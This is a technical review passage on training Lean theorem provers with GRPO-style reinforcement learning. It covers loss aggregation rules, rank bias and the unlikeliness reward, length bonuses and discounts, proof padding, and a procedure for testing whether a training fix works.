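Weighting all tokens equally has a drawback of its own. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call GRPO's standard rule *sequence aggregation* and the alternative, a plain average over all the tokens in a group, *token aggregation*. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, uses the second rule. With rewards of 1 and 0, the two objectives are proportional to

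$$\text{sequence: } \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar\delta_+ - \bar\delta_-\right) \qquad \text{token: } \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\bar\delta_-\right)$$

where N is the number of tokens in the group, $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of accepted and rejected responses, and the δ terms are the average loss terms of each kind, without their advantages. The two rules compute those averages differently, the first over responses and the second over tokens. Under token aggregation, the longer kind of response dominates the update.

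Huang and colleagues propose a compromise, *balanced aggregation*. It averages over the tokens of accepted and rejected responses separately, then weights each average by the number of responses in it. The next table applies all three rules to a group of four proofs. Two are accepted, with 100 and 400 tokens, and two are rejected, with 1,000 tokens each. Each accepted proof has an advantage of +1 and each rejected proof has an advantage of −1.

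| Rule | Accepted, 100 tokens | Accepted, 400 tokens | Both rejected proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence aggregation | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Token aggregation | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Balanced aggregation | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Rejected proofs may well be longer than accepted ones in Lean too, for the same reasons that most accepted proofs are short. With token aggregation, most of each update would then go toward making long failures less probable. This could also lower the probability of valid long proofs that share steps with those failures.

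Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers, using groups of 16. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training on six tests, five in mathematics and one in coding.

| Model and training set | Sequence | Token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
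| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Token aggregation reached a higher peak than sequence aggregation in three of the four settings, but it lost more accuracy by the end in all four. Balanced aggregation ranked first in three settings, but led by more than half a point in only one. It ranked first in only two when a problem counted as solved if any of eight answers was right, which is closer to how people use a prover.

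They explain the pattern by proposing that sequence aggregation does the most harm when response lengths vary a lot, while token aggregation does the most harm when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. The lengths they measured fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more varied lengths and a smaller gap between right and wrong answers than Qwen3-1.7B, and token aggregation generally worked better for it. Anyone training a prover can measure the variation in length and the gap between right and wrong answers before choosing a rule.

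### Why rare proofs get left behind

A statement can have several valid proofs, some much more probable under the model than others. He et al. studied how training affects the improbable ones in Lean.

They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as it was before reinforcement learning. Their 9,600 training theorems came mostly from the Lean Workbook problems that Wu and colleagues' search had solved. The model went through the set once, attempting each theorem 32 times. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly raised the success rate when the model had between one and 16 attempts per theorem. The gain shrank with more attempts, and with several hundred the trained model did worse than the original.

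Pass@N at large N depends on theorems that the model rarely proves. Suppose training multiplies the chance of success on every theorem by 1.2.

| Chance of success before training | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 points | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 2.5 points | 0 |
| 1 in 512 | 0.04 points | 6.7 points |

He et al. conclude that training improves pass@N mainly by raising probabilities that are close to 1/N. To see whether GRPO did this, they ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the original model, then checked whether training had raised the probability of each accepted proof. The more likely an accepted proof was under the original model, the more often training raised its probability, and it almost never did so for the least likely ones. They call this *rank bias*.

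The result is surprising because GRPO's objective gives the same reward for the same relative increase in a proof's probability, whether the proof is likely or unlikely, and an unlikely proof needs a smaller absolute increase to achieve it. He et al. suspect that the cause is the optimiser, which turns the objective into changes in the model's parameters.

A small calculation suggests that plain gradient ascent could account for part of the bias. Suppose a model writes one valid proof 30% of the time, another valid proof 3% of the time, and each of 67 different failed attempts 1% of the time, and has a separate adjustable score for each of these outputs. Each score then moves in proportion to how often the model writes that output. One moderate step to increase the success rate raises the common proof from 30% to 34.4% and lowers the rare one from 3.0% to 2.9%, although both have the same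 positive advantage. This happens because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so the common proof's large gain lowers the probability of every other output. A real prover has no separate score for each proof, so this only illustrates a possible cause.

He et al. also reproduced rank bias in a toy task where a small network chose one of 128 actions, some of which earned a reward. Each output was a single action, so none was longer than another. Rank bias can therefore arise without differences in length, and it is a separate problem from how the loss is averaged.

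### Paying more for the less likely proof

Their main remedy, the *unlikeliness reward*, pays a little less for an accepted proof the more probable it was:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not, and β is 0.25. The ranks here run from 1 for the likeliest attempt in the group to G for the least likely. (The paper's definition also mentions a rank of 0. Counting from 0 would lower every reward for an accepted proof by β/G.) Rejected proofs earn nothing whatever their rank.

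In a group of four where Lean accepts only the likeliest and the least likely attempt, the advantages change as follows.

| Attempt | Lean's verdict | Ordinary advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | accepted | +1.00 | 0.81 | +0.78 |
| Second | rejected | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Third | rejected | −1.00 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Least likely | accepted | +1.00 | 1.00 | +1.19 |

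The rare proof now gets about one and a half times the advantage of the common one. When Lean accepts every attempt at a theorem, the rank penalty would give equally correct proofs different advantages, so He and colleagues skip those groups. They write that Lean's verdict still determines whether the update raises or lowers each proof's probability. This isn't quite true when nearly all the attempts succeed. If Lean rejects only the three least likely of 32 attempts, the likeliest accepted proof gets an advantage of about −0.1 and the least likely accepted proof about +0.7, while ordinary GRPO would give both +0.32. The update then trains against a correct proof, though this may do little harm when the model has 28 other successes.

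The second remedy is to make more than one optimisation pass over each batch. Clipping stops an accepted proof from contributing once its probability has risen by a set proportion. The likely proofs reach that limit first, so later passes train on the less likely ones. For a batch of 16 theorems, writing and checking the proofs took about 120 seconds and each pass about 70, so a second pass made training roughly 37% slower. Training became unstable with four passes.

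He et al. counted how many training theorems each model proved, with 32 attempts at each theorem. The run went through the set only once, so every theorem was new to the model when it made those attempts.

| Run | Passes | KL penalty | Theorems proved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | none | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Extra pass | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| Two extra passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
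| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and extra pass | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The combined fix more than doubled GRPO's gain over the original model, from 153 theorems to 358. But it differs from the default in the reward, the number of passes and the KL penalty, which is five times as strong. The two runs with two passes differ only in the reward, and the unlikeliness reward added 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the set. In a separate run, the stronger KL penalty alone kept pass@N from deteriorating but did not raise it much above the original model's, and the least likely proofs still fell behind.

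On the held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved results at large N but slightly worsened them at one and two attempts. The combined fix also reversed the rank bias, so training raised the probability of unlikely proofs more often than it did for likely ones. Extra passes alone left the bias in place but strengthened the updates enough to raise the probability of unlikely proofs too. The number of different proofs per step fell throughout the other runs, but with the combined fix it fell at first and then recovered, perhaps because a proof receives less reward once it becomes dominant.

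In a final run on about 11,000 theorems, He and colleagues compared their model with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. DeepSeek had trained the latter from the same starting model, using ordinary GRPO and unreleased data.

| Model | miniF2F, pass@32 | miniF2F, pass@128 | Held-out set, pass@32 | Held-out set, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1% | 49.2% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 49.2% | 51.2% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
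| Combined fix | 48.8% | 50.6% | 84.3% | 88.8% |

The two trained models perform about equally well. On miniF2F, they differ by one or two problems out of 244. On the held-out set, the new model is slightly behind at 32 attempts and slightly ahead at 128. The fix should produce this pattern, but the gaps are close to the measurement error. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is better evidence that an open recipe can match DeepSeek's than that the unlikeliness reward works. The evidence for the reward comes from the controlled runs.

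### An indirect bonus for length

The unlikeliness reward probably favours longer proofs, although it does not explicitly depend on length. This is an inference, since He and colleagues published no proof lengths. As in the toy model of proof steps, a proof tends to become less probable as it gets longer. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.97 on average, a particular 100-token proof has a probability of about 5%, and a 400-token proof about 0.0005%. When Lean accepts both, the longer one will usually rank as less likely and receive a higher reward.

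A proof's length is only loosely linked to its probability. A 20-token proof with an unusual hint, whose tokens have an average probability of 0.7, has a probability of 0.08% and would rank below the routine 100-token proof. The reward then favours the short, surprising proof, as its designers intended.

The reward could also favour padding, because adding useless steps to a proof makes it less probable. But with 32 attempts, the least likely proof can receive at most 1.32 times the reward of the most likely one, however long it is. And if the model starts padding proofs in a particular way, those proofs become likely and lose their advantage, whereas an explicit length bonus would keep rewarding them.

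The experiments provide little evidence about long proofs, because He and colleagues cut every attempt off at 512 tokens. The limit hardly affected their model, since more than 99.5% of its attempts fit within it, but all the rare proofs in the study were therefore fairly short. For a prover that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its Lean code, a ranking by total probability would mostly reflect the length of the reasoning. He and colleagues leave open whether the method helps such models. One could instead rank attempts by their average log-probability per token, or by the probability of the Lean code alone, but their results don't show whether either would work.

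### Weighting by difficulty while preferring short answers

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, strengthen the signal from hard problems and reward short answers at the same time. They worked with mathematics problems in ordinary language, where a program checks the final answer. Their method multiplies positive advantages by w(ρ) and negative ones by w(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of correct answers in the group and

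$$w(\rho) = 0.4 + \frac{1.1}{1 + e^{10(\rho - 0.75)}}$$

This weight is close to 1.5 for hard problems and falls steeply around ρ = 0.75. The results below are for groups of eight, the size they used.

| Correct answers | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Total positive | Total negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +3.96 | −0.24 | 3.96 | 1.71 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.42 | −1.42 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
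| 7 of 8 | +0.24 | −3.96 | 1.71 | 3.96 |

A single success on a hard problem now counts 16 times as much as each success on an easy one, compared with seven times under ordinary GRPO. But the positive and negative parts still add up to the same total, 5.67, for hard and easy problems. Training now mostly reinforces the rare success on hard problems and mostly suppresses the rare failure on easy ones.

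The preference for brevity enters through the reward. A correct answer earns

$$e^{-0.05z}$$

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average for correct answers in the group. If half the correct answers have 100 tokens and half have 400, they earn 1.05 and 0.95. The difference looks small, but GRPO can magnify it. If all eight answers are correct, length is the only thing that distinguishes them, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns the rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The difficulty weights then make these +0.48 for the short answers and −1.50 for the long ones. By these formulas, a long correct answer to an easy problem gets a push downwards about six times as strong as a wrong answer to a problem with one success in eight.

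Zhang and Zuo added the parts one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives pass@1 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the average answer length on the 2024 competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.1% | 29.2% | 6,990 |
| GRPO with the length reward | 43.8% | 30.8% | 5,275 |
| With difficulty weights added | 45.8% | 32.5% | 5,323 |
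| With a penalty of −1 for wrong answers added | 47.0% | 34.5% | 6,104 |

The difficulty weights added about two points on each test and left the answers about as short as before. Zhang and Zuo always used them together with the length reward, so their effect without it is unknown, and did no formal search over the settings. AIME has few problems, and pass@1 doesn't measure whether the model lost rare solutions.

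Given valid proofs of 100 and 400 tokens, Zhang and Zuo's reward is higher for the shorter one, while the unlikeliness reward is usually higher for the longer one. Zhang and Zuo's difficulty weights don't depend on length, so one could train a prover with them and leave out the preference for short answers.

### What has support from Lean

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *GDEPO* that many Lean provers use only the verifier's verdict as a reward, to avoid giving correct proofs negative advantages. Their method addresses the same problem by letting the verdict alone set the sign of the advantage, while other rewards, such as one for concise proofs, change only its size. A long correct proof can then count for less than a short one, but training never penalises it.

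Yan and colleagues also change the sampling. When every attempt at a theorem fails, the model tries again with a new group, up to a set limit such as three rounds. With eight attempts per round, three rounds raise the chance of proving a theorem with a 5% pass rate from 34% to 71%. Training then uses only the group that contains the success and takes extra optimisation steps on it. The advantage calculation leaves out the earlier failures, so one success after 23 failures would get an ordinary advantage of 2.65 instead of the 4.80 it would get in a single group of 24. The extra steps partly make up for this. They report that the whole method improves results on PutnamBench by 84%, presumably relative to a low starting score.

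There are signs in other Lean projects of the loss of variety that He and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues found that late in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell. Since this also happened during fine-tuning, GRPO can't be the only cause. They countered it by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from, and they report that this raised pass@N. Averaging takes little compute and needs no change to the reward, but it moves the whole model part of the way back to its starting point and doesn't specifically target rare proofs.

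*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL gained nothing when the number of attempts rose from 32 to 64, but that starting it from 15 different proof outlines produced new successes. The paper interprets the plateau as a collapse in variety. The plateau alone is weak evidence for this, because He and colleagues measured a two-point gain for the same model between 32 and 128 attempts on miniF2F. The improvement from the outlines is stronger evidence, because irrelevant changes to the prompt did not have the same effect.

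The evidence on averaging the loss comes from informal mathematics and coding, but Lean projects have adopted the results. For example, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) uses DAPO's token-level loss. The formulas give the same weights for a Lean proof, but the effect on accuracy may differ because informal models write mostly reasoning and their answers run to thousands of tokens. The difficulty weights in *GRPO-LEAD* have also been tried only on problems with a final answer.

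For a Lean prover that writes short proofs without long reasoning, the unlikeliness reward with a second optimisation pass is the best-tested way to preserve rare proofs, and model averaging is an easy addition. With either, it makes sense to record the length of accepted proofs and the average lengths of accepted and rejected attempts in each group, to see whether the reward is lengthening proofs and whether rejected attempts are dominating the loss.

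## Whether to reward or penalise proof length

The methods so far affect long proofs indirectly, through sampling, weighting or the averaging of the loss. The reward can also depend directly on length. A *length discount* gives shorter accepted proofs more reward, to encourage simpler proofs that Lean checks faster. A *length bonus* gives longer accepted proofs more reward, so that the model keeps learning from them.

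For a proof of L steps, let R be 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Simple versions of the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{discount}} = R\,\gamma^{L} \qquad r_{\text{bonus}} = R\,(1 + \lambda L)$$

Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.01, and Lean accepts three proofs of the same statement, with 10, 40 and 80 steps. The table gives their GRPO advantages in a group of just these three proofs and in a group that also includes three rejected attempts.

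| Proof | Discount, no rejections | Bonus, no rejections | Discount, three rejections | Bonus, three rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | +1.24 | −1.16 | +1.57 | +0.51 |
| 40 steps | −0.02 | −0.12 | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| 80 steps | −1.21 | +1.28 | +0.31 | +1.45 |
| Each rejected proof | none | none | −0.93 | −0.96 |

With three rejections, every accepted proof still gets a positive advantage, and length changes only the size of that advantage. With no rejections, either length term makes the model less likely to write some of its correct proofs, as the length reward in *GRPO-LEAD* can. Weakening the term doesn't help, since the advantages are still +1.17, +0.10 and −1.27 with γ at 0.999. A run can avoid this by skipping groups in which every attempt succeeds, but the discount can still do harm when few attempts fail. With only one rejection, the 80-step proof gets a negative advantage.

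### Comparing proofs or comparing statements

GRPO compares only attempts at the same statement, so a length bonus does not give extra weight to theorems that need long proofs, even though the usual argument for the bonus is that the model sees too few of them. Suppose the model proves one statement in 10 steps and another in 80, each in one of eight attempts. The discount multiplies the two rewards by 0.90 and 0.45, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels both factors and gives each proof an advantage of +2.65. The bonus cancels in the same way, so it matters only when one statement has accepted proofs of different lengths, and there it favours the most roundabout one.

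(Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the bonus does reach across statements. The 80-step proof then gets +1.58 and the 10-step proof +0.96. But the bonus still favours roundabout proofs within each statement.)

A weight on the whole group can favour statements that need long proofs without changing which proof of a statement the model prefers:

$$A_i = w(s)\,\frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad w(s) = \sqrt{\frac{m(s)}{M}}$$

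Here m(s) is the length of the shortest known proof of statement s, and M is the average of m(s) over the training set. If M is 40, statements whose shortest known proofs have 10, 40 and 80 steps get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.41. Padding a proof doesn't change the weight once the run has a shorter proof of the same statement. The weight will be too high for a statement whose only known proof is padded, and too low for one that needs a single `nlinarith` call with hints that are hard to find. If the aim is to favour hard statements, the pass rate measures difficulty more directly.

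*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses a cruder rule of this kind to train a Lean prover. It samples a statement less often once the prover has found a one-tactic proof of it, because no shorter proof exists. It also samples a statement less often if the prover has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it.

### How large a bonus would have to be

In the toy model where each step succeeds with probability q, a proof of L steps earns on average

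$$\gamma^L q^L = (\gamma q)^L$$

under the discount. With γ at 0.99, the discount has the same effect as making every step 1% less likely to succeed. A bonus has to work against $q^L$ instead. At q = 0.9, a 10-step route to a theorem succeeds about 1,600 times as often as an 80-step route, so the long route would need 1,600 times the reward to be equally attractive. The bonus in the table gives it 1.6 times. At q = 0.99, a factor of two would be enough.

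A small bonus for length therefore does almost nothing to preserve a weak prover's long proofs, and a bonus large enough to preserve them would also strongly reward useless steps.

### Published provers mostly discount length

Published provers that include length in the training signal usually penalise it, as Dong and colleagues' prover and STP do. AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, receives −1 for each step, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Kripner and Straka's prover receives minus the depth of its proof tree, which penalises long chains but doesn't penalise a proof for having many parts. For example, a proof with 80 tactics has depth 80 if they form a single chain, but depth 45 if the proof splits after ten tactics into two branches of 35.

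Length penalties can also help a search finish. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes a prover for Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols. The reward drops by 1 for each step, partly so that a search that loops or wanders builds up a large negative reward. It drops further for steps that take a long time to run or that increase the number of possible next moves.

Strong provers can be trained without a length term in the reward. The main prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* gets a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and −1 otherwise.

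### The nearest thing to a test of a length bonus

An appendix to *Leanabell-Prover-V2* comes closest to testing a length bonus. The team used DAPO to train a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 3,800 statements that the prover had initially proved in one to four of eight attempts. In one run, the reward for an accepted proof included a term for the number of tactics.

| Reward | miniF2F, pass@32 |
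|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.1% |
| Lean's verdict only | 68.4% |
| Verdict and number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Verdict and use of powerful tactics | 68.0% |
| Verdict and number of goals closed by each tactic | 67.2% |

The tactic-count reward raised the score by 0.8 points, or two problems out of 244. The other two extra rewards lowered it by one and three problems, so a gain of two could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether the run rewarded longer proofs. The published formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, but the text describes proofs with fewer tactics as better. Taken literally, the formula would give the three proofs in the earlier example rewards of 11, 41 and 81. The 10-step proof would then get a negative advantage even with three rejected attempts in the group. The team published no proof lengths that would settle the question, and they describe the overall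 results of their extra rewards as unfavourable.

Nobody else seems to have published an experiment that directly rewards a prover for longer formal proofs. A length bonus therefore has no reliable experimental support, though no experiment has ruled it out.

The same team did find that long outputs can need protection from being underweighted in the loss. Training collapsed when they averaged the loss within each response, as GRPO does, but stayed stable with DAPO's token-level loss. Most of the tokens were written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about long Lean proofs, but changing how the loss is averaged is a safer first step than rewarding length.

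### Padding

The easiest way to collect a length bonus is to add steps that do nothing. These two lines could go just before the final `nlinarith` in the opening Lean example:

```lean
  have p1 : 1 = 1 := rfl
  have p2 : 2 = 2 := rfl
```

Lean accepts both, and the proof grows from three tactics to five. Adding 70 such lines to a 10-step proof raises its reward under the example bonus from 1.1 to 1.8. If the model writes each line correctly 99.9% of the time, the padding makes Lean 7% less likely to accept the proof but raises the reward for an accepted proof by 64%.

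A run can reduce the incentive by simplifying each accepted proof before measuring it. With S(p) as the simplified version of proof p, the bonus becomes

$$r = R\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,|S(p)|\bigr)$$

The simplifier has to run repeatedly. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalises statistical learning theory in Lean, points out that deleting one unused `have` can leave another unused, if only the first one relied on it. Repeated runs remove both lines before they can earn any reward.

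Kripner and Straka's simplifier removes one tactic at a time and checks whether the rest of the proof still works. After each successful removal it starts again, because one deletion can make another possible. In a representative run, it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. They train on the simplified proofs. Their search also rejects any tactic that leads back to an earlier goal on the same path. This rule rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics, and it would catch a model that rewrites x as x + 0 and back again.

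Removing useless steps one at a time misses padding whose parts depend on one another. A model could restate h as 0 ≤ (x − y)² + 0, derive another restatement from that, and cite only the last restatement in the call to `nlinarith`. Deleting any one step would then break the proof, because a later step uses it.

Bourigault (2026), in *LeanPolish*, measured how much a more thorough symbolic clean-up shortens proofs. Her program deletes unused facts, merges repeated ones and tries shorter tactics where a goal closes.

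| Source of proofs | Tokens removed in the main run |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 on 19 PutnamBench problems | 6.1% |
| AxiomProver on the 2025 Putnam competition | 1.3% |
| Human-written proofs in mathlib | 0.27% |

Repeating the clean-up until nothing changed raised the first two figures to 27.5% and 16.1%. Provers evidently differ greatly in how much they pad, so a simplifier tested on one may miss the kinds of padding another produces. Experiments with a trained simplifier show that symbolic clean-up can also leave a lot of padding.

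### Most of the length is unnecessary

The strongest evidence against using length as a target comes from *ProofOptimizer* (ICLR 2026), which had a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly rewrite correct proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2. Each round started from the shortest version that Lean had accepted so far. The model wrote 64 new versions in each of the first six rounds and 1,024 in each of the last two.

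| Test set | Proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

A proof of a 1968 Putnam problem about the difference between 22/7 and π shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. A bonus for length would have rewarded the model for more than a thousand unnecessary tokens. A separate run with far more attempts shortened four proofs of 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by 44% to 54%. The original four proofs came from an earlier version of Seed-Prover, which had used 4,357 lines of Lean for one problem.

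The team attribute the excess length to training that rewards only correctness. They did not compare provers trained with and without a length penalty, so the cause remains uncertain, but these provers wrote long proofs without a bonus for length. This is consistent with the earlier finding that accepted proofs are mostly short, because even the shortest of a model's attempts can contain a lot of waste. Not all length is waste, however. The PutnamBench proofs still averaged 811 tokens after more than 2,400 rewriting attempts each, although a better simplifier might shorten them further.

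The team also tested whether simplified proofs make better training data. They fine-tuned two copies of their base model on the same problems, one with Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and one with simplified versions averaging 85. The copy trained on simplified proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F at pass@32, which is roughly five problems if the figure is in percentage points. They call this result preliminary. The simplifier started from the same base model, so its proofs may have been closer to that model's style, which could explain some of the gain.

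In *Learn from Failure* (2024), a propositional logic experiment, a model trained on proofs drawn from the shortest four of ten for each theorem did better on unseen theorems than one trained on proofs of any length. But the longer examples contained more failed attempts and backtracking, so this result, like the *ProofOptimizer* one, supports removing wasted steps from training proofs, but not removing theorems that need long proofs.

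### What a length penalty costs

*ProofOptimizer* also shows what happens when a model trains directly for short proofs. In its reinforcement-learning version, the reward for a valid rewrite y of a proof x is

$$\frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|}$$

if y is no longer than x, and zero otherwise. A rewrite that cuts 80 tokens to 40 earns 0.5, as does one that cuts 800 to 400, so a long original is not at a disadvantage. The table compares this version with one trained by expert iteration, which learns from the shortest of several valid rewrites. It gives the average reduction from a single attempt and then from the best of 32, measured after a basic clean-up.

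| Training | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 49.0%, 72.3% | 8.2%, 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on length | 63.6%, 70.9% | 14.9%, 21.1% |

Rewarding brevity made a typical attempt much better but the best of 32 slightly worse, because the model's attempts became more alike. This loss of variety may be acceptable in a model that simplifies proofs, but it might cause a prover to lose the only route to a hard theorem. Using one model to find proofs and another to shorten them before they enter the training data avoids this risk.

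Shorter proofs don't always check faster, which weakens one argument for a length penalty. After simplification, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs checked more than 10% faster, but some proofs became much slower. *Lean Refactor* (2026) gives an example from a 2001 competition problem about four whole numbers. The short proof tries every value of one of them up to 525 and runs slow tactics on hundreds of cases. A proof of more than 130 lines does the arithmetic explicitly and checks over 20 times faster.

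If checking time is the problem, a run can penalise it directly. *ProofOptimizer* repeated its rewriting with Lean's *heartbeat* count, a measure of computational work, in place of length. The number of miniF2F proofs that checked more than 10% faster rose from 114 to 138 out of 194, and the short but slow proofs disappeared. The proofs were slightly longer than those from the length-based version.

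### Length in written reasoning

If a prover writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before 300 tokens of Lean, a reward based on total length depends almost entirely on the length of the reasoning.

Experiments on written reasoning show how a length bonus can fail. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), rewarding longer correct answers made the reasoning grow longer very rapidly. A second reward favoured short correct answers but penalised wrong answers less if they were long, to encourage more thought on hard questions. With enough training, the model began to repeat itself on hard questions instead of solving them. A penalty for repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved the results.

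This doesn't always happen. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model with a reward based on format and length, and the longest repeated passage in its answers shrank early in training and then stayed stable. That measure would miss padding made of differently worded useless steps, which is easy to write in Lean.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, address the opposite problem, reasoning that grows longer without getting much better. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, changes the reward to

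$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of response i, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and α is 0.33. Applied to the three accepted proofs of 10, 40 and 80 steps, this gives rewards of 0.93, 0.77 and 0.62. Proofs of 100, 400 and 800 steps would get the same rewards, so a problem that needs long answers pays no extra penalty.

The formula multiplies the reward for correctness instead of subtracting a charge for length. Under a subtractive rule of R − 0.02L, a correct proof of 80 steps would earn −0.6 and a wrong one of one step −0.02, so giving up early would pay. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtractive penalties made answers shorter but lowered accuracy at every strength they tried. (Kripner and Straka can safely charge for depth because their prover collects the reward only after completing a proof.)

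They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GRPO with rescaled rewards | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

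The rescaled version was more accurate than ordinary GRPO on all three tests and produced much shorter answers. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, though these results don't establish that explanation. A fixed limit worked much less well, especially on problems that need long answers. In another comparison, training with a limit of 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy from GRPO's 41.0% to 32.5% on AIME 2024, but only from 87.2% to 86.5% on the easier MATH-500.

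Even the relative penalty can work against correct answers. Li and colleagues choose α so that a correct answer of average length almost always keeps an advantage of at least zero, which requires

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \mathrm{mean}(\hat R)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the group before rescaling. The three-proof group fails this test, since the left side is 0.75 and the mean is 0.77. They leave out groups in which every answer earns the full reward. Their experiments covered mathematics with final answers, coding and chat. The method looks suitable for the reasoning that a prover writes before its Lean code, but whether it preserves the ability to find long formal proofs is untested.

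### When to use a length term

By default, the reward should not include a length term for the formal proof. Simplifying accepted proofs before fine-tuning on them gives most of the benefit of discounting the reward for length, without penalising the prover for finding a long proof.

A mild discount for length is defensible when a statement has several accepted proofs and the shorter ones are better for the purpose, for instance because people will read them. The discount should multiply Lean's pass/fail result, depend on a proof's length relative only to other proofs of the same statement, and never make an accepted proof's advantage negative. If the real concern is checking time or the compute used for long reasoning, the penalty should apply to that quantity, not to the number of proof steps.

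Current evidence does not justify a bonus for longer proofs of the same statement. If the model is losing rare proofs, the rank-based unlikeliness reward addresses that more directly. If it sees too few theorems that need long proofs, the run can sample those theorems more often or give them more weight. They can be identified by the length of their shortest simplified proof, with the pass rate used to check that they are also hard.

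## How to tell whether a fix worked

If a prover's miniF2F score rises by two points after someone adds a pass-rate filter to training, the gain may come from the filter, extra compute or a lucky seed. The average can also rise while the prover gets worse on the hardest theorems.

### A test procedure

1. Train the baseline and the changed recipe from the same checkpoint, on the same statements, with the same number of proof attempts. If the change makes each attempt more expensive, as an extra optimisation pass does, compare them at equal GPU-hours too.
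2. Test both models and the checkpoint they started from, with the same prompt, token limit, Lean version and time limit. A recipe that beats the baseline at pass@512 but falls below the starting checkpoint has only done less damage.
3. Make about 1,024 attempts at each test problem and calculate pass@N for several values of N, such as 1, 8, 32, 128 and 512.
4. Group the problems by the starting checkpoint's pass rate and report each group separately.
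5. Count the problems that each trained model newly solves and newly loses.
6. Simplify the accepted proofs and compare their lengths on problems that both models solve.
7. Count the distinct proofs of each problem.
8. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds per recipe.

One batch of attempts is enough for every value of N. If c of M attempts at a problem succeed, the estimate of pass@N for that problem is

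$$1 - \binom{M-c}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of N attempts that contain a success. With three successes in 1,024 attempts, pass@32 is 9% and pass@512 is 87.5%.

Grouping problems by difficulty requires a separate batch of attempts from the ones used to measure improvement. A problem that the starting checkpoint proves once in 64 attempts on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 32. If it is placed in the "unsolved" group, the same checkpoint still has a 40% chance of solving it in the next 32 attempts without any training. Chance also affects counts of gained and lost problems, so it helps to test the starting checkpoint twice and count how many problems it solves in only one of the two runs.

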